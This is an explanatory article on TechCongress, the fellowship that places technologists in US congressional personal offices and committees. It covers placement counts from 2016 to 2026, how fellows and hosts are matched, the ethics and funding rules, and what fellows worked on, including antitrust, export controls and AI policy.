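# Congressional offices and committees that host TechCongress fellows

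## What does it mean for an office to host a TechCongress fellow?

TechCongress is a nonpartisan nonprofit that pays computer scientists, engineers and other technologists to spend about a year as policy advisers in the US Congress. The host, a member's office or a committee, assigns and supervises the fellow's work, and TechCongress pays the stipend. TechCongress listed 137 fellows from 2016 to 2026. More than half of them worked for an individual senator or representative, and nearly all the others for a committee.

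Travis Moore, a former congressional staffer, founded TechCongress in 2015 because he had struggled to find technical expertise in Congress. Moore (2021), in *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, told a House committee that in 2013 he had to advise his boss, Rep. Henry Waxman, how to vote on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill to let companies and the government share data about cyber threats. He needed to know what counts as personally identifiable information, and what it would mean for a company or the Department of Homeland Security to anonymize data. He found nobody on the congressional staff who could help, so he asked a tech company's lobbyist. In 2021, he estimated that fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) adds that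 he modeled TechCongress on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowship, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill.

TechCongress's first class had two fellows, John Costello and JC Cannon, appointed for nine months, according to *TechCongress Announces First Class of Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2016), a press release from New America, the think tank that incubated the program. The two places drew 213 applications, according to Gabrielson's *TechCongress fellowship aims to translate language between tech, legislative communities* (2016). TechCongress announced 15 placements for its 2026 cohort.

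### The kinds of host

Every senator and representative has a personal office, whose staff handle everything that comes before that member, including floor votes, constituent complaints and bills the member wants to introduce. A few legislative aides divide this work, so a fellow there may cover many subjects. Stephen Duraiswamy, who joined Rep. Matt Van Epps (R-TN) in 2026, took on space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for that year. A fellow in a personal office can brief the member before a vote, draft a letter to a federal agency or work up a bill, but cannot initiate a hearing, because committees hold hearings.

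The Speaker of the House, the floor leaders and the whips (who count and gather their party's votes) help decide what reaches the floor and when. Their staff work for the whole party as well as for the member. TechCongress lists three fellows under a party leader's title: two with Nancy Pelosi as Speaker and one with John Thune when he was Senate majority whip. The counts below treat these placements as being in personal offices.

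Committees do the detailed work on legislation. A standing committee is permanent, and its chamber's rules set its jurisdiction, the subjects on which it may write bills and hold hearings. Most bills go first to a committee, whose members take evidence at hearings and then amend the text at a meeting called a markup. A fellow on committee staff therefore tends to have fewer subjects and more power over each. Alexander Koch, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's staff in 2026, had two subjects, export controls and semiconductors. A fellow's portfolio may follow the agencies the committee oversees. SIIA, a software industry association, describes a fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee whose work covered the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department and the White House science office.

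Many committees divide their jurisdiction among subcommittees, and a fellow may work for only one or two of them. The House Appropriations Committee writes the bills that fund the government, and Jhonatan Ewunetie, a 2024 fellow there, joined its subcommittee on transportation and housing. TechCongress listed his subjects as transportation data and the rules for autonomous vehicles.

The House or Senate sets up a select committee for a particular purpose. House select committees usually investigate and make recommendations, while standing committees write the bills. Two of them have hosted fellows, one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and one on the modernization of Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has also hosted a fellow, but despite its name, it is permanent and writes bills.

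Nearly every committee also has two separate staffs. The majority staff work for the chair, who belongs to the party that controls the chamber and decides which hearings to hold and which bills to take up. The minority staff work for the other party's members, preparing questions, suggesting witnesses and writing amendments that often fail. When control of the chamber changes, the two staffs switch roles. In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee had a fellow on each staff. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for that year lists Joe Putnik with the majority and Sabelo Mhlambi with the minority, both working partly on antitrust.

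The House Digital Service, which hosted a fellow in 2022, fits none of these categories. It builds and improves software for the House as an institution.

Fellows in personal offices may also do committee work, because members rely on their own staff for help with their committee assignments. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* for January 2024 lists Candace Moix as joining Sen. Peter Welch's office to support his work on the Commerce and Judiciary committees. Tie Hardy, in Rep. Mikie Sherrill's office, worked with her on the China select committee. *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation of the program's first three classes, attributed seven of ten decisions to host a fellow to committee assignments. A count of personal offices will therefore understate how much committee work fellows do.

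### What fellows do all day

TechCongress tells applicants that a fellow's work depends on the host. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* compares each office to a small business with its own culture and procedures. It says fellows commonly read bills, follow the news, meet people who want something from the office, and advise other staffers on technology. The job advertisement that America's Future (2026) carried lists more ambitious work, including writing legislation, organizing hearings and investigations, and building coalitions.

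Shorr's interviews give the best idea of how common each kind of work was, at least for the early years. He asked ten fellows which tools they had used. Seven named letters from a member to an agency or company, six had staffed hearings, and five named meetings in the office. Three mentioned roundtables, and three mentioned internal memos. Only two had worked on bills. Resolutions, amendments, commissioned studies and finding information on deadline were each mentioned once. Five fellows were only in about their third month when he spoke to them, which probably lowers the count for bills, since those take longest. But TechCongress also warns applicants that passing legislation during a fellowship is rare.

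Letters are common partly because they are easy to learn. The fellows disagreed about how useful they are. One thought a letter could shame its recipient into acting, while another said an office that really cared should legislate. They agreed more about meetings. Lobbyists and companies visit congressional offices constantly, and a fellow who knows how a product works can tell the member's staff when a claim about it is wrong. Shorr called fellows in this role "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors." Moore had lacked similar help in 2013.

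A host doesn't pay the fellow's salary, but its staff do have to spend time on the fellow. One fellow told Shorr that at first he had probably created more work than he saved, because colleagues had to fix what he produced. This stage seems to have been short. Fellows and supervisors described fellows having real responsibility within a month or two, and one fellow covered a departing colleague's job until the office found a replacement. Shorr's report is friendly to the program. He wrote that he was not probing for weaknesses, and he put his more critical findings in a separate, confidential report. He did note that some fellows had ended up in dysfunctional offices.

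Fellows follow the same House or Senate ethics rules as staff, along with the host's own rules. The host decides how far they take part in party politics. One supervisor kept fellows off politically charged topics as a matter of policy, while another saw no reason to restrict them. Some practical points were still unsettled in 2021, when Moore asked Congress to clarify that an office may lend a fellow a desk, a badge and a laptop.

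TechCongress also tells applicants that they will advise on policy and will not deliver products, though there are exceptions. TechCongress (2025) credits fellows with creating an electronic system for submitting bills and a digital signature tool that the House now uses. In 2026, La Chiara Landrum was helping House Appropriations track its proceedings, and Evan Straka was developing AI-assisted workflows for staff in Sen. Mark Warner's office alongside his policy work.

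Fellows join on one of two tracks. The early-career track, the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, takes people with two to six years of experience. The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship takes those with eight or more, and applicants with seven may join either track. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* gives the senior stipend as $96,750 a year. Seven of the 15 fellows placed in 2026 were senior.

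TechCongress describes the senior term as 13 months and the early-career term as 11. In the cohort starting in January 2027, senior fellows serve through December, with an optional extra month, and early-career fellows serve through October, with an optional two weeks. Fellows spend the first six weeks on orientation and finding a host, so a host can expect a senior fellow for about ten and a half months and an early-career fellow for about eight and a half, before any extension.

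### The placement lists and how to count them

In 2021 Moore urged Congress to publish a register of fellows, their hosts and their funding sources. He said no comprehensive list existed at the time, even of the fellowship programs. The record of who hosted whom therefore comes mostly from TechCongress, whose alumni page has 95 entries, from 2016 to the June 2023 cohort. Its placement announcements add 13 fellows for 2024, 14 for 2025 and 15 for 2026, for a total of 137.

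Of these fellows, 81 were in personal offices and 54 were with committees, counting subcommittees as committees. The committee total includes the four Digital Service Fellows of 2020. The alumni page gives no host for them, but Moore thanked the House modernization committee for hosting the team. The remaining two are Jennifer Hernandez, who was at the House Digital Service, and Ellie Sakhaee, a 2021 fellow with no host listed.

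| Cohorts starting in | Fellows | Personal offices | Committees | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2018 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 2021 | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 (no host listed) |
| 2022 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 (House Digital Service) |
| 2023 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| 2024 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 2026 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
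| **Total** | **137** | **81** | **54** | **2** |

Personal offices now host a larger share of fellows. Through 2020 the split between personal offices and committees was almost even, at 20 to 19, and in the three most recent cohorts it was 28 to 14. The four Digital Service Fellows account for some of the early committee total, and the cohorts are so small that a few individual choices can change the split.

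The 137 entries are probably 136 people, because Leisel Bogan appears with Sen. Warner in 2019 and a Liesel Bogan appears among the Digital Service Fellows a year later. Some entries are vaguer than others. For example, the alumni page lists Cannon with the Ways and Means Democrats, while Shorr's list of interviewees places him on the minority staff of the health subcommittee.

A more serious gap is that 22 of the 54 committee placements, including all twelve in the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, are listed by TechCongress without saying whether the fellow joined Republican or Democratic staff. Anyone who wants to know whether the two parties host fellows equally has to find that information elsewhere or count those placements as unknown.

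The published totals are also inconsistent. Bertelsmann Foundation's *BFF Spotlight*, an interview with Moore apparently from early 2024, put the number at 109, one more than the lists show for that date. Adding the 14 fellows of 2025 gives 123, the total TechCongress published in June 2025. But *Congressional Innovation Fellowships Accepting Applications for 2025 Class* (2024), a notice from the Computing Research Association (CRA), had already reported "over 119" in July 2024. In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* raised the total to 130. That increase remains unexplained, since the lists show no new cohort after June. Roll Call reported 140 in February 2026, while that year's fellows were still looking for hosts. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026), Khan, who manages the program's recruitment, wrote "nearly 140" that summer, which is consistent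 with 137.

The 2026 cohort has a smaller mismatch. TechCongress (2026) reported that 16 fellows arrived that January, and it later announced placements for 15. The sixteenth, Chris Pisani, is not among the 137. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* includes his biography without a host or a reason for the omission.

TechCongress also has a list of hosts on its impact page, but that list doesn't fully match the placement lists. It leaves out Sen. Jacky Rosen, who hosted a fellow in 2024, and most of the members who first hosted one after that. It includes Sen. Mitt Romney (R-UT), but the placement lists don't name him as any fellow's host. They also give no host for Sakhaee, but TechCongress doesn't link Sakhaee to Romney, so the count includes no placement for Romney.

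## How do offices and fellows choose each other?

Offices and fellows choose each other in a short hiring season early in the year. TechCongress selects the fellows, trains them and introduces them to Congress, but it does not approve or assign hosts. Each office decides whom to interview and who gets an offer, and fellows can refuse.

### The match, step by step

Fellows arrive in early January for three weeks of orientation. In 2026, the first week covered the structure of Congress, committee jurisdictions and how a bill becomes law. In the second week, fellows learned to write memos and plan hearings. Former fellows described their own fellowships, and some sessions covered how the norms and hierarchy of a personal office differ from those of a committee. By the last few days, fellows were learning how to research offices that might need their expertise.

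Orientation ended on January 29 with a launch event on Capitol Hill, where the fellows met staff from offices interested in hosting them. Some of those offices worked on export controls, national security or foreign affairs, and others on the resilience of the electric grid.

TechCongress then emails the names, biographies and contact details of the whole cohort to offices and committees in both chambers. According to *How to host a fellow*, TechCongress's guide for congressional staff, an office with room for a fellow can write directly to any fellow it is interested in, or ask TechCongress's deputy director for an introduction. TechCongress also encourages fellows to approach offices themselves, and uses its own contacts to arrange conversations for them.

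Each office follows its own process for hiring fellows and may interview as many of them as it likes. TechCongress asks interviewers not to raise age, religion, family status or anything else irrelevant to the job. It encourages fellows to use the interview to learn about the office's priorities, politics and working style. One supervisor told David Shorr, for his 2018 evaluation of the program, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, that interviews were a chance to see whether a candidate picked up on social cues. The supervisor thought this showed who would cope in a congressional office.

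Each office can host only one fellow, so it makes one offer at a time and can try another fellow if the first says no. A committee's majority and minority staffs seem to count as separate offices, since each side of House Judiciary had a fellow in 2025. The House modernization committee was an exception to the limit, with a team of four Digital Service Fellows in 2020. Offices don't need permission from TechCongress, an ethics committee or anyone else in the House or Senate, and TechCongress doesn't require supervisors to check in afterwards.

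TechCongress's host guide says the placement period lasts about two and a half weeks, while TechCongress tells applicants to expect three. In 2026, interviews ran through February and March. TechCongress also tells applicants that every fellow has found a placement. That claim appears beside an old count of 95 fellows, so it may not cover Chris Pisani, the 2026 fellow whose biography TechCongress published without naming a host.

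Fellows don't always end up where they planned. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, but went to the office of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, which TechCongress lists as a host on its *Our impact* page. "This was totally unexpected," she told Roll Call. Under the process that TechCongress now describes, Pelosi's staff would have had to make Houed an offer, and she would have had to accept it, although Roll Call's wording, that she "was placed" there, makes it sound like an assignment.

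Some early fellows urged Moore and his colleague to be very direct about which placements to take, and not to worry about staying out of the decision. Shorr, who reported this advice, also found that some fellows had ended up in dysfunctional offices.

Committees that handle classified material can be harder to join. TechCongress doesn't require fellows to hold a security clearance, and it warns them that committees needing one may be reluctant to host them. A fellow without a clearance can't read classified documents or attend classified briefings, and so would miss much of the committee's work. The background investigation for a clearance can take months, and an early-career fellow spends only about eight and a half months with the host. Even so, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has hosted a fellow.

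### Who pays, and what the ethics rules allow

TechCongress pays fellows a stipend and tells hosts that ethics rules forbid them to add to it. That claim is easier to confirm for the House than for the Senate.

The House has banned private funding of its official work since 1977, and the ban covers free labor as well as money. The *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and don't give special interests an undue advantage. Members may choose which fellows work in their offices, but neither they nor their staff may raise or hand out money for a program that places fellows there. The reasoning goes back to a commission that, according to a 1990 House Ethics Committee letter to members, opposed letting private corporations or anyone else pay for the House's official business and wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds.

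The committee defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career education program who is still paid by an employer. TechCongress doesn't fit this definition neatly because it pays a stipend and also takes people early in their careers. In a closer example from the manual, a visiting fellow receives a stipend and health insurance from an educational program in Washington, an arrangement the committee considers acceptable.

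The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2023), last updated in June 2026, sets further rules for House committees. A committee can't reimburse a fellow's expenses from its own funds, even for travel on committee business. The sponsor can pay, or the chair can pay personally. Fellows get no House benefits, and they don't count toward the ceiling on a committee's staff, so a committee that has reached its ceiling can still take a fellow. The handbook strongly encourages a written agreement on the terms of the fellow's service.

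The Senate also bans private subsidies but makes an exception for educational fellowships. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator must decide whether a program qualifies. Whether a Senate office can add to a fellow's pay is less clear. The committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) tells offices to combine outside pay with any Senate salary when determining whether a fellow must file a financial disclosure report, which implies that a fellow may sometimes receive both.

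A senator who supervises a fellow with outside pay must report the source and amount on a form that the public can inspect. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) requires the first report within a week after the fellow completes more than four weeks of service, then others every quarter and when the fellow leaves. TechCongress tells hosts to file within 30 days and to send the form to the Ethics Committee, but the form's instructions are to send it to the Senate Office of Public Records. A fellow who works full-time for more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The $96,750 senior stipend is well below the rate of pay at which personal financial disclosure starts, which was $150,160 in 2025.

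Both chambers restrict what fellows can work on. A House office may not give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, and a Senate fellow must avoid issues in which the funder has an interest. For a TechCongress fellow, an obvious example would be Congress's policy on fellowships, which Moore has asked it to change.

### Can an office host two years in a row?

TechCongress says it has a policy against placing fellows with the same host in consecutive years. According to its host guide, an office that has just had a fellow "likely wouldn't be eligible" for the next cycle. The guide describes the policy as consistent with ethics rules that fellows shouldn't replace full-time employees.

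This limit is TechCongress's own policy and does not appear in the ethics committees' guidance on fellows. The nearest House wording, that unpaid help must not "supplant the normal and regular duties of paid employees," applies to volunteers. The Senate Ethics Committee comes closer, saying that a fellowship shouldn't be used to perform the core functions of Senate employees. An office that filled the same position with a new fellow every January might have trouble meeting that standard, so the policy is a sensible precaution.

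It is also not a firm rule. Sen. Mark Warner hosted fellows from the 2022, 2023 and 2024 cohorts, according to TechCongress's placement lists. Sen. Mike Rounds and the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee both hosted in 2025 and 2026.

The guide is undated, and it doesn't say when the policy began or list any exceptions. Warner's three years may have come before the policy. That is less likely for the two hosts that repeated in 2026, unless the policy is very new. Foreign Affairs may have been able to host again because it hired its 2025 fellow, Rahul Hebbar, as permanent staff, which made the next fellow less likely to be filling in for a missing employee. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain Rounds.

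A strict ban would also be hard for TechCongress to enforce under its current hiring process, since offices don't have to clear their offers with it. It could leave recent hosts off its email or advise fellows against joining them. The word "likely" in the guide probably describes the practice accurately.

### Why offices want a fellow

The best evidence on offices' motives is old and comes from Shorr's 2018 evaluation. He interviewed ten fellows (both members of the 2016 class, three from 2017 and five who were still serving) and seven of their supervisors (four Democrats and three Republicans). Most of the decisions to host depended mainly on committee assignments.

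Shorr opened his interviews by asking what had drawn the office to technology. No particular issues stood out, though he had expected some to. Three fellows each said "Tech touches everything," and two more fellows and six of the seven supervisors said something similar. A former supervisor gave the example of driverless cars, which involve transportation, telecommunications, spectrum and traffic safety, and therefore several committees. An office might therefore host a fellow because of one committee assignment and still find work for them on many subjects.

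Some supervisors had hosted fellows from other programs and preferred those from TechCongress. One said that some Robert Wood Johnson fellows tended to want to watch, while TechCongress fellows wanted to do as much as the office would let them. Another thought fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which helps place scientists in government, had trouble getting beyond their research specialties. Media attention was also a motive. A supervisor told Shorr that politicians "naturally chase the news," and that offices would value technologists more as technology got more coverage.

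Most of the people Shorr interviewed did not find technology policy especially partisan. Several who worked on cybersecurity called it bipartisan. The consistent exception was net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally. They saw Republicans as closer to the telecommunications companies and Democrats as closer to the tech industry. Democrats also asked corporations harder questions, while Republicans were tougher on government agencies. One fellow warned that anyone who pushed harder than was usual for their party should expect resistance.

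These findings have limits. The sample included only ten fellows, and every supervisor in it had chosen to host one, so the interviews don't show why other offices declined. Moore, the program's director, had also asked for the evaluation. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress while the interviews were under way, which made technology unusually prominent. Offices in 2026 may have quite different reasons for hosting fellows, especially now that many want help with AI.

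### When a host hires its fellow

TechCongress hopes that after a good year with a fellow, an office will pay for the expertise from its own budget. By the time of Shorr's evaluation, this had happened twice, both times with 2017 fellows. Chris Soghoian stayed with Sen. Ron Wyden (D-OR), and Sunmin Kim stayed with Sen. Brian Schatz (D-HI).

By December 2025, TechCongress counted 35 alumni who had become congressional staff, out of the 130 fellows it said it had placed. Five of them were from that year's cohort of 14:

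| 2025 fellow | Hired by | Title | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Sandagata | Sen. Cynthia Lummis (R-WY) | Policy Advisor | AI, export controls, data center permitting |
| Dhruv Kathuria | Rep. Jan Schakowsky (D-IL) | Legislative Assistant | Consumer protection, telecommunications, labor and trade |
| Ilona Bodnar | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Technical Policy Advisor | Emerging technologies, procurement, cybersecurity |
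| Joshua Chavez | Rep. John McGuire (R-VA) | Legislative Assistant | Defense technology, cybersecurity, trade |
| Rahul Hebbar | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Professional Staff Member | Export controls, technology standards, internet freedom |

More than a quarter of fellows is a high rate for a program that began with two people, but the figure covers jobs anywhere in Congress, not just with a fellow's own host. It also appears to be a running total, which would include people who have since left. Some of the jobs are only partly about technology. Kathuria's portfolio, for instance, begins with labor and trade.

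### The objection to outside money

When an outside organization pays someone to advise a member of Congress, that organization may gain influence over policy. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that sponsors congressional fellows itself, makes this case in detail in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. POGO examined Senate forms filed mostly from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14 percent of the supervisors' reports did not name the source of the fellow's pay. Many fellows had no forms at all. Of 230 Senate placements in AAAS's alumni directory from 2008 to 2018, only 30 percent had both required forms on file.

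POGO also gave the example of a fellow whom the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 in a year when he worked on an energy bill for the Senate energy committee, which POGO described as a conflict. The society had lobbied for nuclear provisions that the Senate added to the bill. POGO didn't claim that the society had used him deliberately, but it thought the arrangement appeared to break Senate rules. In the House, nobody would have had to disclose the payment, because the House had no equivalent disclosure form.

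The objection became better known in October 2023, when Politico reported on AI fellows whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to leading AI companies. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the report for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, more than a dozen such fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, including in the offices of Sens. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner.

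Politico's reporting that year concerned fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service and AAAS, which are separate from TechCongress. The programs are easy to confuse because they share hosts. Blumenthal had a TechCongress fellow in 2018, and Rounds had TechCongress fellows in 2025 and 2026. Horizon fellows also joined TechCongress fellows for a tour of the Capitol and the launch event in January 2026. Despite this overlap, Open Philanthropy's grants to other programs are not evidence about who pays for TechCongress.

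TechCongress does have safeguards. Its fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest that would rule out a congressional fellowship. TechCongress's definition of a conflict covers past, present and future work, paid or unpaid, as well as board seats, consultancies and the financial interests of a partner or dependents. The host, not TechCongress, then directs the fellow's work.

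That deals with a fellow's own interests better than with a donor's. POGO noted that when a program raises money from several donors, the Senate form only has to name the program. A public report on a TechCongress fellow can therefore list only TechCongress as the source. TechCongress's host guide doesn't name the donors either, so a cautious office would have to look elsewhere to find out whose interests its fellow should avoid.

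A sponsor can also influence Congress without directing anyone's work, by deciding what kinds of expertise to offer. For 2027, TechCongress wanted one or two fellows with backgrounds in climate and energy, government innovation, or scientific research. Offices choose freely, but only among the fellows TechCongress has selected.

An office can avoid this by recruiting for itself. Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) announced in October 2026 that he would hire a fellow to work only on AI in his personal office during the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. This appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited personal staff solely for AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran said the fellow would be in addition to the legislative staffer who would normally handle the subject. He wanted someone with experience in AI, policy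 research or national security.

Moran's position is almost the reverse of the one Shorr found in 2018. He does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, so he has less access to their expert staff. His seat on the China select committee gives him some access to expert staff, but that committee can't send bills to the House floor. Irwin does not say who will pay the new fellow. If the House does, the fellow will be an ordinary employee under the ethics rules, despite the title, and the rules on outside sponsors won't apply.

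## Which committees have hosted fellows, and what did the fellows do there?

Nineteen committees have hosted TechCongress fellows, for 54 placements in all. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee has had the most, with nine. Committee fellows have worked on antitrust, cybersecurity, privacy and the government's own technology. Many recent fellows have worked on AI or chip exports.

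| Committee | Placements | Cohort years | Republican staff | Democratic staff | Party not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | 9 | 2017, 2019–2023, 2025 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| House Judiciary | 5 | 2020, 2023, 2025, 2026 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| House Foreign Affairs | 5 | 2021–2023, 2025, 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate Commerce | 4 | 2020–2023 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| House Oversight | 4 | 2016, 2017, 2021, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
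| House Energy and Commerce | 3 | 2019, 2020, 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| House select committee on China | 3 | 2023, 2025, 2026 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| House Appropriations | 3 | 2024–2026 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Judiciary | 2 | 2021, 2022 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The other 16 placements were at ten committees. The House modernization committee hosted the four Digital Service Fellows of 2020. Ways and Means, Senate Banking and House Science had two fellows each. House Homeland Security and the Senate committees on Rules, Finance, Foreign Relations, Intelligence and Small Business had one each.

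Where TechCongress gives only "majority" or "minority," the table lists a party based on which party controlled the chamber at the time. The alumni page doesn't give even that for 2023, but TechCongress' January placement announcement and *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) do. They supply the party for nine of the 22 committee placements where it was unclear, leaving 13 unclear.

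### Who handles which technology questions

No single committee is in charge of all technology policy. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, told the Daily Dot that several committees would handle it. A question about AI may belong to one committee because it involves privacy and to another because it involves copyright or exports.

The two Judiciary committees handle antitrust, intellectual property, surveillance and constitutional questions such as free speech. All seven of their fellows worked at least partly on antitrust. In the Senate, Marissa Gerchick and Divya Goel joined the antitrust subcommittee's Democratic majority staff. In the House, Meha Ahluwalia worked on antitrust and intellectual property for the Democrats in 2023, and Yalini Prabhakaran covered those subjects as well as AI and surveillance in 2026. Joe Putnik, the only Republican placement, spent most of his time with the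 subcommittee on the Constitution and limited government, where he worked on AI and the First Amendment.

Senate Judiciary also has a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025), the subcommittee held a hearing on whistleblowers' allegations that Meta had buried research on child safety. TechCongress lists no fellow with that subcommittee.

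The Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce committees both cover telecommunications and consumer protection, which includes much of the law on privacy and online safety. In June 2026, leading House members agreed to add provisions on privacy and data brokers (companies that buy and sell personal information) to a children's internet safety bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026).

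Senate Commerce also oversees science agencies and technical standards, so its fellows worked on a wide range of subjects. Alice Hau, who joined the Republican minority in 2021, covered research funding, international standards, cybersecurity education and supply chains for critical technology, according to SIIA. Andre Barbe, who also worked for the Republicans, covered AI, semiconductors, privacy and connectivity in 2023. Noam Kantor worked for the Democrats in 2020, and Dev Jhaveri joined the consumer protection subcommittee in 2022. TechCongress's placement lists don't give subjects for Kantor, Jhaveri or the three Energy and Commerce fellows (Nate Wilkins, Zach Barnes and Lacey Strahm).

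Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight both deal with how the federal government buys, secures and uses technology. The Senate committee is also responsible for much of the government's work on cyberattacks. In 2023 it had fellows on both parties' staffs. Jasmine Suarez worked for the Democrats on cybersecurity, AI, defense procurement and updating federal computer systems, while Victoria Anderson worked for the Republicans on national security. This even split fits what people who worked on cybersecurity told Shorr in 2018, that the subject was bipartisan. In 2025, Ilona Bodnar covered cybersecurity and critical infrastructure for the committee's Democrats.

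The House Oversight Committee can investigate private companies as well as agencies. In May 2026, for example, it wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his possible conflicts of interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The committee's fellow that year, Rae Moar, worked for the Democratic minority on government oversight, including agencies' use of AI, privacy, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. Joshua Kravitz joined the committee's subcommittee on government operations in 2021.

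House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking handle export controls, the rules on which technologies companies may sell abroad. In April 2026, House Foreign Affairs approved several bipartisan bills to close what its members saw as loopholes giving China access to American technology, including Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). One would ban sales of the most essential chipmaking equipment to China and other countries of concern. Another would reward people who report export violations, and a third would authorize sanctions for stealing AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Alexander Koch had just joined the Republican staff of House Foreign Affairs to work on this area, and Pranay Mittal and Rahul Hebbar had covered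 similar subjects there in 2023 and 2025.

The China select committee's last two fellows, Akash Wasil and Hope Mango, both worked on AI and semiconductors.

### More committee fellows now go to the House

Through 2023, 20 committee placements were in the House and 20 were in the Senate. In the next three cohorts, 12 of 14 were in the House. The two Senate placements went to Bodnar and Lars Schönander, who joined the Small Business Committee in 2024 to work on federal technology procurement and small-business contracting.

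Nine of those 12 House fellows covered AI, semiconductors or export controls. They included Dean Alderucci, an AI specialist at House Science, and Pauls Toma, who worked on AI and blockchain for the Republicans on a House Appropriations subcommittee.

None of the 14 was at Senate Commerce, Senate Judiciary or House Energy and Commerce, even though those committees handle much of the legislation on privacy and online safety. Some of their members did host fellows in their personal offices. Five senators who attended a 2021 Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on children's online safety have done so since 2024: Amy Klobuchar, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Todd Young and Cynthia Lummis. Rep. Lori Trahan, who has served on Energy and Commerce's consumer protection subcommittee, had a fellow working on privacy in 2026. The numbers are small enough that the pattern would have changed if a few fellows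 had taken different offers.

All 11 placements at Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs and the China committee were with Republican staff. Energy and Commerce hosted its three fellows while Republicans were in the minority, and has hosted none since they won the House in 2022. A minority staff is usually smaller, so it may have had more use for an extra person it didn't have to pay. But Foreign Affairs Republicans hosted two fellows in the minority and three in the majority, so that explanation doesn't fit them. They may have continued because they liked their first fellows.

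### The antitrust report, the privacy bill and the digital service pilot

TechCongress says its fellows helped draft the House antitrust subcommittee's 2020 report on tech monopolies. Anna Lenhart, a former IBM data scientist, was the fellow there. TechCongress' *Anna Lenhart* places her on the then-Democratic majority staff, and FAS's *Anna Lenhart* also describes her as a fellow on the investigation.

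The subcommittee was investigating whether Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook were competing unfairly. Over 16 months, it collected 1,287,997 documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees. Sixty antitrust experts also made submissions. Lenhart (2026) gives these figures in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* and credits the research with making the July 2020 hearing more than theater, because the four chief executives did not expect such specific questions.

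Lenhart told the journalist Justin Hendrix, in his *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023), that she had come to Congress to work on automated decision systems. When she talked to the antitrust team, she realized that such systems carried out much of the conduct they were studying, like the one that chooses which seller's product Amazon features. She joined the investigation for a year and studied the cloud computing market, web browsers, and how platforms used their competitors' data to develop rival products. She remembered reading the documents the subcommittee had collected late into the night.

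Her account is mostly about research, but the report depended on that research, so "helping draft" seems a fair description. She was still a fellow when the report came out, since her fellowship ended around January 6, 2021. Congress hadn't passed the main antitrust bills that followed the report by the end of 2022, and Lenhart told Hendrix that she was devastated.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill to set national privacy rules, also failed. Energy and Commerce approved it almost unanimously, but California Democrats then opposed it. Strahm, a fellow from the June 2022 cohort, was on the committee's Republican minority staff that year. She could have worked on the bill, but TechCongress lists only her host, not what she did there. The committee voted in July, so she may have arrived too late for most of the drafting.

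Lenhart also worked on privacy policy that year, but by then she was a permanent aide to Trahan. That work is an example of what a fellowship can lead to, rather than of what fellows did. Trahan had just joined Energy and Commerce and had no technology portfolio, so Lenhart built one.

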